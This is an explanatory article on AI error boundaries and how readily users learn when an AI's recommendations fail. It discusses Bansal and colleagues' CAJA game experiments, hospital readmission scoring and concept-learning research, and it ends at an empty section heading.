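# How simple and how random an AI's errors are, and how easily users learn them

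## What is an AI's error boundary, and why would a user need to know it?

An AI system's error boundary separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. The boundary matters most when an AI recommends an action and a person makes the decision, as in medicine, courts and lending. The person can accept the recommendation or override it by making a different decision. To choose well, they need to know something about where the system fails, and how easily they can learn this may depend on how simple and regular the failures are.

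Hospital readmission is one example. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina has almost 1,200 beds and discharges more than 100 patients on an average day, too many for staff to give each one every kind of support after they leave. *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Sperber, Haas and colleagues, 2026) describes a score that the hospital introduced in 2017 to find the patients most likely to have an unplanned readmission. Software from the medical records company Epic calculates the score, from 0 to 100, using the patient's age, laboratory results, diagnoses, medications and past use of the hospital. It displays the score in red, yellow or green, and clinicians decide how to respond.

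To simplify, suppose the software only recommends for or against a costly support programme, and a doctor trusts it for elderly patients but not for young ones. If the doctor is wrong about when to trust it, he or she may accept its recommendation against the programme for an elderly woman who needs it, and she goes home without help. Or the doctor may override its correct recommendation against the programme for a young man, and a place goes to someone who doesn't need it.

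Both mistakes are older than machine learning. In their 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See call relying on automation inappropriately "misuse" and rejecting capable automation "disuse". Their examples of misuse include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. As an example of disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

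### The boundary and the user's picture of it

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) formally defined the error boundary and reported experiments on how its properties affect what users learn. It built on their earlier study of updates to AI systems. The field has stayed small, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier work compared different patterns of AI error.

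Their definition starts from a repeated cycle. An input x arrives, such as a patient's record. The AI, which is a function h, recommends an action h(x). The person accepts or overrides. A reward follows, which depends on the action taken, on the action that would have been best, and on costs such as time. The rewards summed over many rounds are the team's performance. The error boundary is then a function of the input and the AI's output together:

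(x, h(x)) → {right, wrong}

A failure rule, f, carries the same information as a formula: f is true of the inputs on which the AI errs. (Bansal and colleagues use the letter f for both, so that it is true of the AI's successes in their definition and of its failures in their examples.)

The error boundary is easy to confuse with the decision boundary, which separates the inputs that get one recommendation from those that get another. For example, a classifier might recommend the support programme for everyone over 75 and nobody else, so its decision boundary is age 75. If the patients who need the programme are those who live alone, the classifier errs on people over 75 who live with someone and on younger people who live alone. Describing this error boundary takes two features, age and living alone, and the classifier doesn't use the second. So a user can understand exactly how the classifier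 works and still not know when it is wrong.

Accuracy measures the share of inputs that fall on the right side of the error boundary, but not which inputs fall on the wrong side. For example, two classifiers that each err on 50 of 1,000 patients are both 95% accurate. If the first errs on exactly the 50 young patients with low blood pressure, a doctor who knows this can override those 50 recommendations, accept the other 950, and never act on bad advice. If the second classifier's errors follow no pattern, the doctor can either accept everything and act on 50 bad recommendations, or work through all 1,000 cases again.

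A more accurate system can leave its user worse off. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who works for a year with a readmission classifier that is 95% accurate and learns that its advice on elderly patients is reliable. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor is unaware of the new errors and may now take the wrong action for some of these patients.

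Lee and See use separate terms for knowing how good a system is and knowing where it is good. Trust is well calibrated when it matches the system's capability, and it has high resolution when it rises and falls with differences in that capability. If a doctor trusts a 95% accurate classifier to that same degree for every patient, the trust is calibrated on average but has no resolution.

What the doctor needs is a mental model, meaning the user's own belief about where the AI succeeds and fails. In the notation of Bansal and colleagues, it is a function

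m : x′ → {T, F}

where T marks the inputs on which the person trusts the AI. Bad advice gets through when m gives T and the AI is wrong; good advice goes to waste when m gives F and the AI is right. A more realistic model might return a probability instead of a plain yes or no, and might take account of what the AI recommended and how confident it was.

The prime on x′ marks the features that the person can see, which may differ from those the AI uses. A doctor may know that a patient does not take his tablets, which the electronic record does not show, while the software has the latest test results and trends that the doctor has not looked at. Even when the features are the same, people build their mental models from a limited number of cases and with limited memory. They may also lack feedback. Sperber and colleagues report that readmission is uncommon at Duke and that the team that discharged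 a patient often does not handle the return, so staff rarely see whether acting on the score helped.

### Parsimony, stochasticity and dimensionality

Two equally accurate AIs can differ in how hard their failures are to learn. Bansal and colleagues identify two relevant properties of the error boundary, parsimony (how simple it is) and stochasticity (how random it is), and one property of the task, dimensionality (how many features describe each case).

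Parsimony is the shortness of the failure rule. To measure it one needs a language for rules, and they use disjunctive normal form, a standard format in logic. The smallest unit is a literal, a single condition such as "age = old". A conjunction is a set of literals that must all hold. A rule is a list of conjunctions, and it is true of a case if at least one of them is. Their example is a system that gives bad advice on older patients with high blood pressure and on younger patients with low blood pressure. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the rule reads:

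(age = old ∧ blood pressure = high) ∨ (age = young ∧ blood pressure = low)

That rule has two conjunctions of two literals each. A system that fails only on young patients with low blood pressure has a simpler rule, with one conjunction of two literals.

Longer rules tend to cover more failures. If the four combinations of age and blood pressure are equally common, the shorter rule covers a quarter of all patients and the longer one covers half. But adding a literal to a conjunction reduces the number of failures, because each further condition narrows the group. Anyone comparing a short rule with a long one therefore has to check whether the AI failed more often under one of them.

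The length of a rule also depends on the user's vocabulary. A doctor who thinks in terms of "blood pressure typical for the patient's age" can state the four-literal rule above as a single condition. Bansal and colleagues grant that a real error boundary could belong to any class of functions. They chose this format because it lets an experimenter vary complexity in countable steps, and they argue that any other choice would need further assumptions about how people represent error boundaries. That is a fair reason to use it in a laboratory, but it doesn't show that users think in conjunctions.

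Stochasticity is how far failures depart from the rule by chance. Two probabilities describe it: P(err|¬f), that the AI errs on a case where the rule does not hold, and P(err|f), that it errs on a case where the rule does hold. For a deterministic boundary, the pair is (0, 1). For example, the AI always fails on young patients with low blood pressure and never on anyone else. If it gives correct advice for one in ten of those patients, the pair becomes (0, 0.9). These errors are one-sided because they occur only where the rule holds. With a pair such as (0.1, 0.9), errors are two-sided because the AI sometimes errs on patients outside the rule as well.

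If 20 of 100 patients satisfy the rule, then under (0, 0.9) the AI errs on 18 of those 20 and on none of the other 80. A doctor who knows the rule and overrides the AI on all 20 rejects two correct recommendations and accepts no wrong ones. Under (0.1, 0.9), the AI errs on the same 18 and on eight of the other 80. A doctor who follows the same policy now accepts eight wrong recommendations, even though she knows the rule.

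Task dimensionality, the number of features of each case that the user can see, affects how many rules the user has to consider. If each feature takes two values, there are 12 possible conjunctions of two literals with three features, 60 with six, and 180 with ten. The true rule may be just as short in all three tasks, but the user has to find it among more candidates when there are more features.

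### Why real failures look random

Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why an error boundary can be stochastic, or random, in practice, even though software of this kind usually gives the same output for the same input.

Developers want a classifier to generalise to new patients. One that memorised every past patient would do badly on new ones, so developers prefer a simpler model, which gets some cases close to its decision boundary wrong. The model may be right about one patient near that boundary and wrong about another who is nearly identical, and users have no short rule for predicting which.

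Another is a mismatch between the information the AI uses and what the user sees. Two cases that differ for the AI can look the same to the user, who then sees the AI succeed on one and fail on the other for no apparent reason.

The last is chance in the outcome. A patient who was recovering well may trip on the stairs and be back within a week, which nothing in the record could have predicted. But Bansal and colleagues partly explain this category by features missing from the model, which makes it hard to separate from the mismatch. Al Wahaibi, Al Jaadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine*, note that readmission models typically reach an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.70, whatever the algorithm. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who returned above a randomly chosen one who did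 not; random guessing gets 0.5.) They attribute this largely to things that routine hospital records leave out, such as whether patients take their medication and whether anyone at home can care for them. The software can't distinguish the effects of these factors from chance, but a doctor who has asked about them may see a pattern in its errors.

Statisticians draw a related distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give an introduction to both in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) applies the distinction to people who use AI, who may fail to predict a system because they have seen too little of it or because its behaviour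 is inconsistent, and more experience helps only in the first case.

But whether uncertainty counts as random depends on what the observer knows. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y|x), the variation that remains in an outcome Y for someone who knows x. It stresses that the classification depends on context, since changing which features x includes changes the amount of randomness. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates this with two classes of data points that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is random only to an observer who does not track the microscopic details, although in fundamental physics some randomness remains for any observer.

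The same holds for an AI's errors. Suppose a classifier always errs on young patients with low blood pressure and falling sodium, and never on anyone else. Nine in ten of the young patients with low blood pressure have falling sodium. A doctor who sees only age and blood pressure faces the pair (0, 0.9), while a colleague who also sees the sodium trend faces (0, 1), even though the software makes the same errors for both. In exchange, the colleague has to learn a rule with three literals instead of two and search through one more feature. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the same trade-off for machine learning models: measuring more features per case reduces aleatoric uncertainty but can increase epistemic uncertainty, while collecting more cases does not reduce the aleatoric part.

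### When the boundary matters little

Some users don't need to know an AI's error boundary. *AI Mismatches* (2025) sorts AI products by how easily people can detect an error and how much effort it takes to correct. An irrelevant film recommendation on Netflix takes little effort to correct because the viewer only has to ignore it, so viewers don't need to learn when Netflix gets their taste wrong.

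Let c be the effort of reliably checking one recommendation, L the harm from a bad recommendation that slips through, measured in the same units, and p the probability of error given what the user can see. Checking is worthwhile when p is greater than c/L. In the two-sided case above, p is 0.9 for patients who satisfy the rule and 0.1 for the rest. If c/L is 0.05, the doctor should check everybody, and if it is 0.95, she should check nobody, whether or not she knows the rule. Only when c/L is between 0.1 and 0.9 does knowing the rule help her identify which 20 patients to look at again. An accurate confidence score, a number attached to each recommendation to show how likely it is to be right, can partly serve the same purpose.

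A doctor who doubts the software's readmission prediction cannot easily check it, because she must either repeat the whole assessment herself or wait up to a month to see whether the patient comes back.

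## How can an experiment show whether people learn where an AI fails?

A hospital is a poor place to test whether people learn an AI's error boundary. Researchers cannot choose which patients the software gets wrong, and doctors differ in medical skill as well as in what they know about the software. A doctor who overrides bad advice more often than another may have a better mental model of the AI, or may just be better at predicting readmissions. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) gives these two problems as reasons for studying the question in a game instead. The dissertation covers both 2019 studies, which used the same game.

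### The CAJA game

CAJA is a web-based game in which the player inspects objects on an assembly line, usually 100 of them. Each round has four steps:

1. An object appears, such as a small blue square.
2. An AI adviser named Marvin labels it "defective" or "not defective".
3. The player either accepts Marvin's label or presses a "compute" button, which overrides Marvin and always gives the right label.
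4. The game gives feedback and updates the player's score.

The player sees some features of each object, such as its shape, colour and size, but not its contents. Marvin has access to all the features and still makes errors.

In a real task, people usually learn about the work and the AI at the same time, so an experimenter who sees them improve can't easily tell which they have learned. CAJA avoids this problem by assigning the true labels at random, so practice can't make players better at spotting defects. They can learn only the error boundary of Marvin, the game's AI, whose errors follow a rule about visible features, such as "small and circle".

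Players earn 4 cents in real money for accepting correct advice, lose 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earn nothing for pressing compute. The heavy penalty imitates high-stakes decisions. The researchers tell players the payoffs and Marvin's accuracy, which is 80% at the start, but not where Marvin fails.

With these numbers, a player who always accepts earns nothing on average:

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per round

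A player who always computes also earns nothing. Over 100 rounds, a player who knows the error boundary perfectly accepts the 80 correct recommendations, computes in the other 20 rounds, and earns 80 × 4 cents, or $3.20.

More generally, if p is the probability that Marvin is wrong about the object on the screen, accepting earns 4(1 − p) − 16p cents on average, which is positive only when p is below 0.2. Marvin's overall error rate is exactly 0.2, so someone who knows only how accurate Marvin is has no reason to prefer either button. Players can make a profit only by telling risky objects from safe ones. In Lee and See's terms, the game pays players for the resolution of their trust, not for its average calibration.

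Bansal and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They hired 25 workers for each condition and paid them an average of $20 an hour. They then discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were clicking without trying, which left about 19 per condition. Because some features are easier to notice than others, they gave different workers different rules of the same form. For example, Marvin might fail on blue squares for one worker and on red circles for another.

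An experimenter can change almost everything else about the game, including the number of visible features, the length of the failure rule, how strictly Marvin's errors follow it, and the payoffs. The experimenter can even replace Marvin with a new version halfway through.

### What the workers learned

To track learning over time, Bansal and colleagues calculated each worker's regret in each round, which is the reward for the best choice minus the reward the worker got. Accepting bad advice produces a regret of 16 cents, because the worker loses 16 cents and would have lost nothing by computing. Computing when Marvin was right produces a regret of 4 cents.

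Average regret fell over the rounds. It was highest early in the game and when Marvin made a mistake, because workers had not yet learned to override it there. According to Bansal, regret converged to zero for most workers.

An average across people can fall smoothly even if each person learns in sudden jumps, so it helps to look at an individual. Bansal and colleagues follow one worker through a 100-round game with three visible features. The AI, Marvin, failed on every small circle and on nothing else. Early on, the worker accepted Marvin's label for a small red circle and lost 16 cents. She began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones, and got three of those wrong. The researchers also noted a stage when she overrode Marvin on red circles in general.

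After several mistakes on small blue circles, she learned to override Marvin on those too. She then made one more mistake, on a small red circle. After that, she overrode Marvin on all small circles, whatever their colour, and made no more mistakes. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45. Bansal and colleagues inferred these stages from her clicks, so what she believed at each point is partly guesswork.

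They use the case to distinguish two kinds of partly correct mental model. An over-fitted one misses some of the cases where the AI fails, as hers did when she distrusted Marvin only on small red circles. An over-general one includes cases where the AI is right, as hers would have if she had distrusted it on all small shapes. A mental model can have both faults. For example, "red circles" includes large red circles, which Marvin labelled correctly, and leaves out small blue ones, which it mislabelled.

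In the game, a worker with an over-fitted model keeps accepting bad advice and soon loses money. If her model is over-general, she keeps pressing compute, which pays nothing whether Marvin was right or wrong. She can't tell from her score that an override was needless, so she has to compare Marvin's label with the correct one. Each mistake from an over-general model also costs her 4 cents instead of 16, so a cautious player has less reason to refine it.

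A player who knew that this rule had two conditions and no exceptions could work it out from two failures of different colours. With three features of two values each, there are 12 possible rules with two conditions. A failure on a small red circle eliminates all but three: "small and red", "small and circle" and "red and circle". A failure on a small blue circle then leaves only "small and circle". If red and blue are equally common among the failures, seeing both takes about 15 rounds on average. The worker whose record Bansal and colleagues published took much longer, even though this was one of the simplest rules in the study. Real players may consider other kinds of rule, and they have to remember which objects the AI got wrong.

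In the study of AI updates, the researchers also asked workers when they thought Marvin was wrong. They sorted the answers into correct, partly correct, unsure and wrong without looking at the workers' scores. Workers who gave the correct rule scored highest, followed by those who gave part of it, and then by those who were unsure or wrong.

Bansal takes this as confirmation that better mental models improve team performance. It is only a correlation, since nobody assigned workers a rule to believe, and attentive people may both earn more and write better answers. But the payoffs nearly guarantee a link between knowing the rule and earning money. The match between written answers and scores is more informative. If workers had learned only a vague feeling for which objects were risky, many high scorers would have been unable to state the rule. Their answers therefore seem to be a fair guide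 to what they acted on.

### Weak points in the design

Discarding the lowest-scoring quarter of workers is the most serious problem, because the score is also the outcome of the experiment. A worker who always accepts without looking earns about nothing, but so does an honest worker who tries to find the rule and fails, so the cut removes both. If six of the 25 workers in a condition never learned the rule, the published results could make it look as though everyone did.

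The cut can also distort comparisons between conditions. If 19 of 25 workers learn an easy rule and 13 of 25 learn a hard one, the difference is 24 percentage points. After the cut removes six workers from each group, the shares are 19 of 19 and 13 of 19, and the difference grows to 32 points. If instead all 25 learn the easy rule and 19 of 25 learn the hard one, the true difference is again 24 points, but the cut reduces it to zero.

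The general finding that people learn is better supported. If nobody had learned, removing the lowest scorers would have reduced regret by about the same amount in early and late rounds, leaving the curve lower but still flat. A falling curve therefore means that at least some workers improved, but we can't tell from it what share of ordinary users would.

A better filter would use something other than the score, such as attention checks or a minimum time per decision. An experiment by Schuff and colleagues on predicting an AI's output provides some support for using time. People who took longer made somewhat more correct predictions, which the researchers attributed to differences in participants' willingness to think about the task.

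Bansal and colleagues also report no significance tests, so readers have to judge the differences between conditions from the plots. The groups are small, so the experiments could easily miss a moderate effect or show an apparent one caused by a few unusual workers. With 19 people in each of two conditions, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for behavioural research.

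CAJA's compute button is always right, and using it costs a worker only the 4 cents she gives up when Marvin's advice was good. A doctor who overrides an AI has only her own judgement, which takes time to use. Knowing where the AI fails helps her only if she does better than the AI on those patients. If she and the AI misjudge the same patients, she can know the error boundary perfectly and still send the wrong people home without support. CAJA's perfect override gives knowledge of the boundary the greatest value it could have.

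The game also gives unusually good feedback. A worker who accepts Marvin's label learns immediately and with certainty whether it was right, whereas the staff at Duke rarely learn whether acting on the readmission score helped.

All of this makes CAJA a favourable setting for learning, except that players get no help from background knowledge. A doctor may have some idea of why software would misjudge patients who live alone and suspect a problem after one or two cases, but players have no such idea of why Marvin would fail on small circles. So if people can't learn a certain kind of rule in CAJA, they would probably struggle with it in a hospital too, unless they had good reason to expect it. But they might learn a rule in CAJA and still fail to learn it at work.

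The researchers acknowledged much of this. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a post by members of the team, describes the tool as in an early phase and says the team plans to add explanations and users of varying expertise. Bansal also notes that people may not need a mental model of the AI where they become so skilled that it has nothing to contribute.

### What to measure

Total reward is the natural measure of a team's performance, but it doesn't always show what a person has learned. For example, two workers might each play 100 rounds with a version of Marvin, the AI, that is wrong 20 times. Worker A accepts all 80 correct recommendations but also accepts five of the wrong ones. Worker B rejects all 20 wrong recommendations but also rejects 20 correct ones.

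| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Bad advice overridden | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Reward | $2.40 | $2.40 |
| Total regret | $0.80 | $0.80 |

Worker A's mental model is probably over-fitted and Worker B's over-general. An experimenter can distinguish the two by their rates of correct accepts and correct overrides, but not by reward or regret. The difference matters to a designer because A needs to hear about failures she hasn't noticed, while B needs evidence that the AI is more reliable than she thinks.

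Reward can also mislead when researchers compare conditions, because even the best strategy earns less if the AI's failures are partly random. A lower score therefore need not mean that people have learned less. Bansal adjusts for this by dividing people's scores by the best strategy's score when comparing failures that differ in randomness. Regret addresses the same problem by subtracting people's scores from the best strategy's score.

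The score also depends on which rounds are counted. For rules of different length, Bansal plots the score from only the last 50 rounds, in which perfect play with an 80% accurate Marvin earns $1.60. This measures what workers know by then and leaves out most of the cost of learning it. Someone who finds the rule in round 45 can get the same score as someone who finds it in round 10, although the slower learner may have lost a good deal of money before then.

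Even the rates of accepting and overriding aren't enough to show which rule a person is using. Worker A's five missed failures might all involve small blue circles, or they might be lapses of attention that occurred with every type of object. To find out, a researcher can break the decisions down by type of object or ask the worker to state the rule. Asking is quicker, but people must be able to put their knowledge into words, and the question may prompt them to look for a rule they would otherwise have ignored.

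### Asking users how predictable a system feels

A researcher can also ask users how confident they feel that they can anticipate a system's behaviour, which is called perceived predictability. Schuff and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire that measures it in three parts. The first two correspond to the two kinds of uncertainty. The epistemic part covers whether the user has seen enough of the system, and the aleatory part covers whether the system is consistent. The third part, effective predictability, covers whether the user can tell overall what the system will do.

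The researchers first asked 40 crowdworkers what it means to understand or predict an AI system, and wrote 60 candidate statements. They removed 21 after six experts rated the statements for relevance and clarity. Another 25 crowdworkers then tried out the rest, and most of them also put each statement into their own words. That left 12, which a study with 200 participants reduced to six, two for each part. One of the epistemic statements is "I observed enough system responses to predict how the system behaves." An aleatory one is "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior." Users rate their agreement from 1 to 7, and the score is the mean of the six ratings.

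The 200 participants each saw examples from one of five versions of an invented classifier that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. The versions differed in how many examples people saw and in how consistent the classifier was. Participants predicted its output for three more shapes and then rated the statements. The version they saw accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their scores, and scores differed significantly between six of the ten pairs of versions. The scale therefore detected large differences in predictability, but it detected small ones less reliably.

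The questionnaire's three subscales were also hard to tell apart. The correlations between them ranged from 0.88 to 0.90, and a statistical model with one underlying factor fitted the answers about as well as a model with three. Schuff and colleagues conclude that the overall mean is a sound measure, but they keep the subscales for situations where the scores should differ, such as after long experience with an erratic system. On this evidence, researchers can't count on the subscales to show whether users feel they need more experience or feel that the system is random.

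A second experiment, with 200 new participants, tested the scale on a working program that judged whether restaurant reviews were positive or negative. The program added up scores for individual words, so it made systematic mistakes, such as classifying "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants saw 20 examples, half of them errors, and then predicted the program's output for new sentences. Some groups also saw charts or highlighting that showed how much each word mattered. The researchers added random noise to the word scores for two groups of 25, a medium amount for one and a high amount for the other.

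Noise made people's predictions less accurate, with no significant difference between the two noise levels, but it had no detectable effect on how predictable they found the program. People found the program more predictable when explanations highlighted words than when bar charts showed the same information, but their predictions were no better. Across all participants, the correlation between perceived predictability and correct predictions was only 0.05. The relationship was positive and moderate in a statistical model that also accounted for trust and other factors. In the same model, people who trusted the program more predicted it less accurately.

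Groups of 25 are too small to rule out a modest effect of noise on perceived predictability. Still, people didn't notice how much worse their predictions had become, whereas the participants who judged the invented shape classifier did respond to differences in predictability. Schuff and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", the tendency to believe that one understands something better than one does. People already have opinions about whether a review is positive and may mistake them for knowledge of the program, but they have no such opinions about how to sort abstract shapes into arbitrary classes.

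If that is right, CAJA's random labels remove a source of false confidence that users of real systems have, as well as differences in skill. Workers' reports about Marvin may then be more accurate than a doctor's reports about her software would be.

The scale would need new wording to study error boundaries. One of its statements is "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." In CAJA, a worker who knows that Marvin fails only on small circles would have to disagree, because the true labels are random. She can predict whether Marvin will be right about the next object, but not whether Marvin will call it defective.

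## Do people learn simpler failure rules more easily?

Players of the CAJA game earned more when Marvin's failures followed a rule with one conjunction than with two. But among rules with a single conjunction, players earned more when the conjunction was longer. Bansal and colleagues, who reported both results, advised developers to build AIs with simple error boundaries. Whether the results support that advice depends on why players earned more under some rules than others.

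### One conjunction or two

For some workers, Marvin failed on one group of objects, such as red squares. For others, it failed on two groups, such as red squares and small circles. Each group was defined by two features, and Marvin erred on every object in these groups and on no others. The researchers repeated the comparison with different numbers of visible features, from three to six. They randomly assigned workers different rules of the same form, but with so few workers per condition, the rules in one condition could still have had more eye-catching features than those in another.

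Workers scored higher when the failure rule had one conjunction. A plot in Bansal's dissertation shows earnings over the last 50 rounds, in which perfect play earns $1.60, on a scale that stops at $1.40. Judging by that scale, the average worker earned at least 20 cents less than perfect play even under the easier rules, a little more than the cost of accepting one wrong label.

Some workers who faced two conjunctions may have learned only half the rule. Suppose Marvin is wrong ten times in the last 50 rounds, five times on red squares and five times on small circles. A worker who overrides it only on red squares earns 40 × 4 − 5 × 16 = 80 cents, half the maximum. But the group would also average 80 cents if half the workers knew the whole rule and the other half earned nothing.

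A rule with two conjunctions is also harder to find because there are more possibilities. With n features of two values each, the number of conjunctions with k literals is

C(n, k) × 2^k

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n, and 2^k is the number of ways to give each of them a value. With three features and two literals, this is 3 × 4 = 12. A rule with two such conjunctions is a pair chosen from those 12, and there are 66 pairs. Some pairs are the same rule in different words. For example, "red squares and red circles" and "small red objects and large red objects" both just mean "red". Without these duplicates, 60 rules remain, and six of them are single conditions such as "red". With six features there are 60 conjunctions of two literals and 1,770 pairs.

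Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose. Suppose a player knows that the rule is one conjunction of two literals and learns only from Marvin's failures. After one failure, three rules are still possible if she sees three features, and 15 if she sees six. After three failures, an average of 1.5 rules remain with three features, and 3.4 with six. So a player with a perfect memory needs only a few more failures to handle the extra features. But a real player has to remember the earlier failures, each of which now has six features instead of three.

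The researchers' other 2019 study, on updates to AI systems, also found lower scores when more features were visible. *Beyond Accuracy* does not present its result as a replication or say whether it comes from new sessions, so the two results should count as one piece of evidence.

### Why longer conjunctions did better

Bansal and colleagues also compared single conjunctions of two to six literals. For any given number of features, workers scored higher when the conjunction had more literals. The researchers' explanation is that "the errors become more specific". With six features, there are 60 conjunctions of two literals, 160 of three and 240 of four, so going from two literals to four should have made the game harder if searching through possible rules were the main difficulty.

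This could mean that errors became rarer. Because Marvin fails on every object that satisfies the rule, its accuracy depends on how often such objects appear. If all kinds of object were equally common, Marvin would fail in 25% of rounds under a two-literal rule and in about 3% under a five-literal rule. Over 50 rounds, a worker who learned nothing and accepted every label would then lose 50 cents under the two-literal rule and earn $1.69 under the five-literal rule.

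The game probably showed the objects Marvin fails on as often as needed to make it wrong in about 20% of rounds under every rule. The paper's description of the experiment does not give the failure rate in each condition, but its conclusion refers to systems with "exactly the same accuracy". The plot also suggests equal accuracy, because its scale runs from $0.50 to $1.50 and an average near $1.69 would not fit on it.

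But equal accuracy causes another problem, because it concentrates a longer rule's failures on fewer objects. With six features, there are 64 kinds of object. A two-literal rule covers 16 of them, a four-literal rule covers four, and a six-literal rule covers only one. If Marvin fails 20 times under each rule, a worker with the six-literal rule sees it fail on the same object 20 times and only has to remember that object. A worker with the two-literal rule sees most of the failing objects only once or twice, and some of them never. To do well, she has to generalise from the failures she has seen to objects she hasn't.

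Now imagine a player with a perfect memory who never looks for a rule. She accepts every label unless she has already seen Marvin get an identical object wrong. Suppose that Marvin fails ten times in each half of the game, and that each failure is equally likely to involve any kind of object the rule covers. Her expected scores are:

| Failure rule | Visible features | Kinds of object that fail | Expected score, last 50 rounds |
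|---|---|---|---|
| One conjunction of two literals | 3 | 2 | $1.60 |
| One conjunction of two literals | 6 | 16 | $0.96 |
| One conjunction of four literals | 6 | 4 | $1.57 |
| One conjunction of six literals | 6 | 1 | $1.60 |
| Two conjunctions of two literals, such as "red and square" or "small and circle" | 6 | 32 | $0.59 |

Bansal and colleagues found that workers' scores fell with more features and with a second conjunction, and rose with more literals. A worker who only remembered individual objects, without learning any rule, would produce the same patterns. The results therefore don't show that people find shorter rules easier to discover. Workers may simply have done better when there were fewer objects to remember.

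The worker whose game is described in detail could have been memorising objects too. Her rule covered only two kinds of object, small red circles and small blue circles, and she learned them one at a time. But some workers in the study of updates could state the rule when asked, so memorising objects probably doesn't explain all of the learning.

To test whether a rule's form itself affects how easily people learn it, an experimenter needs rules that differ in form but cover the same number of objects. Psychologists ran that experiment in 1961, using concepts instead of AI failures.

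### Six rules that each cover four objects

Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied how people learn to sort objects into two groups. Their objects had three features with two values each, which makes eight kinds of object, and every concept they tested included four of the eight. There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but only six types, because the rest are the same rules with the features swapped or their values reversed. Here is an example of each type, written as a failure rule for Marvin:

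| Type | Marvin fails on |
|---|---|
| I | Red objects |
| II | Red squares and blue circles |
| III | Red squares and small circles |
| IV | Objects with at least two of the properties small, red and circular |
| V | Red objects except the small red circle, plus the small blue circle |
| VI | Objects with one or all three of the properties small, red and circular |

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird review this study and the research that followed it in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (2013). In one of the original experiments, participants saw the objects one at a time, guessed whether each belonged to the concept, and gradually learned which ones did. In two others, they saw all the objects already sorted, and had to remember the sorting and work out a rule for it. Some participants saw geometrical shapes and others saw everyday objects. The measures included mistakes, response times and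 the accuracy of any rules people gave.

The order of difficulty was much the same throughout. Type I was easiest, followed by Type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and Type VI was hardest. Other researchers have since replicated this order many times.

The player who only memorises objects would do equally well on all six rules, because each requires remembering four objects. Real people do better on some than on others, so the form of a rule affects how easily they learn it. This is better evidence for the importance of parsimony than the CAJA results, although it comes from a different task. Shepard's participants knew they were there to learn a concept, whereas a person using an AI is trying to do something else and has to notice the pattern along the way.

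The 1961 results also show a weakness in measuring simplicity by counting conjunctions and literals. "Red squares and blue circles" and "red squares and small circles" both have two conjunctions of two literals, so Bansal and colleagues would call them equally parsimonious. But people find the first rule easier, probably because they can ignore size, whereas the second involves all three features. The two rules Bansal and colleagues use as illustrations differ in the same way. An AI that fails on older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure has a Type II boundary, while "red and square or small and circle" is Type III.

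Being able to ignore a feature only helps if people can perceive it separately from the others, as they can with size and shape. The hue, brightness and saturation of a colour tend to blend together. With features like these, Type II becomes harder than Types III, IV and V. So the same failure rule can be easier or harder to learn depending on how a system displays its inputs.

### The length of the shortest description

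*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) goes beyond the six types and proposes that a rule's difficulty is, in general, proportional to its Boolean complexity, the number of literals in the shortest equivalent formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not". For example, "red and square, or red and circle" has four literals but means the same as "red", so its Boolean complexity is one. By Feldman's count, the shortest formulas for Shepard's six types have 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 literals, which matches their order of difficulty exactly.

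Feldman tested the idea on a much wider range of concepts, with 41 types in all. Each concept had three or four features and between two and four objects on its smaller side. The objects were drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. The 215 participants were in six groups, and each group saw only concepts with the same number of features and the same division of objects. Within a group, more complex concepts therefore did not have more objects to remember, which avoids the problem with the CAJA comparison.

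For each concept, participants looked for 10 to 20 seconds at a screen showing every possible amoeba, sorted into examples and non-examples of a species. They then saw the amoebas one at a time and classified them from memory. They made more mistakes on more complex concepts.

Participants also did better when the smaller set of amoebas was labelled as examples. Boolean complexity and this labelling effect together explained about half of the variation in accuracy between concepts. According to Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, the labelling effect alone explained almost 20%. Feldman notes that much of the remaining variation was in concepts with four features, which suggests that the theory may be less reliable for real cases, which have many features.

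The labelling effect could explain one of the oldest findings in the field, that people learn concepts with "and" more easily than concepts with "or". "Blue and circle" covers one of the four combinations of colour and shape, and "red or square" covers the other three, so both divide the objects in the same way. On this account, people find "blue and circle" easier because it names the smaller group.

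The same holds for an error boundary. Suppose an AI is right about blue circles and wrong about everything else. In disjunctive normal form, the rule for its failures is "red or square", which has two conjunctions of one literal each. The rule for its successes, "blue and circle", describes the same boundary with only one conjunction. Feldman's results suggest that people would learn this boundary more easily as a rule about when the AI is right. Most AIs in use are right more often than they are wrong, so their failures are usually the smaller group.

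### Simple in which language?

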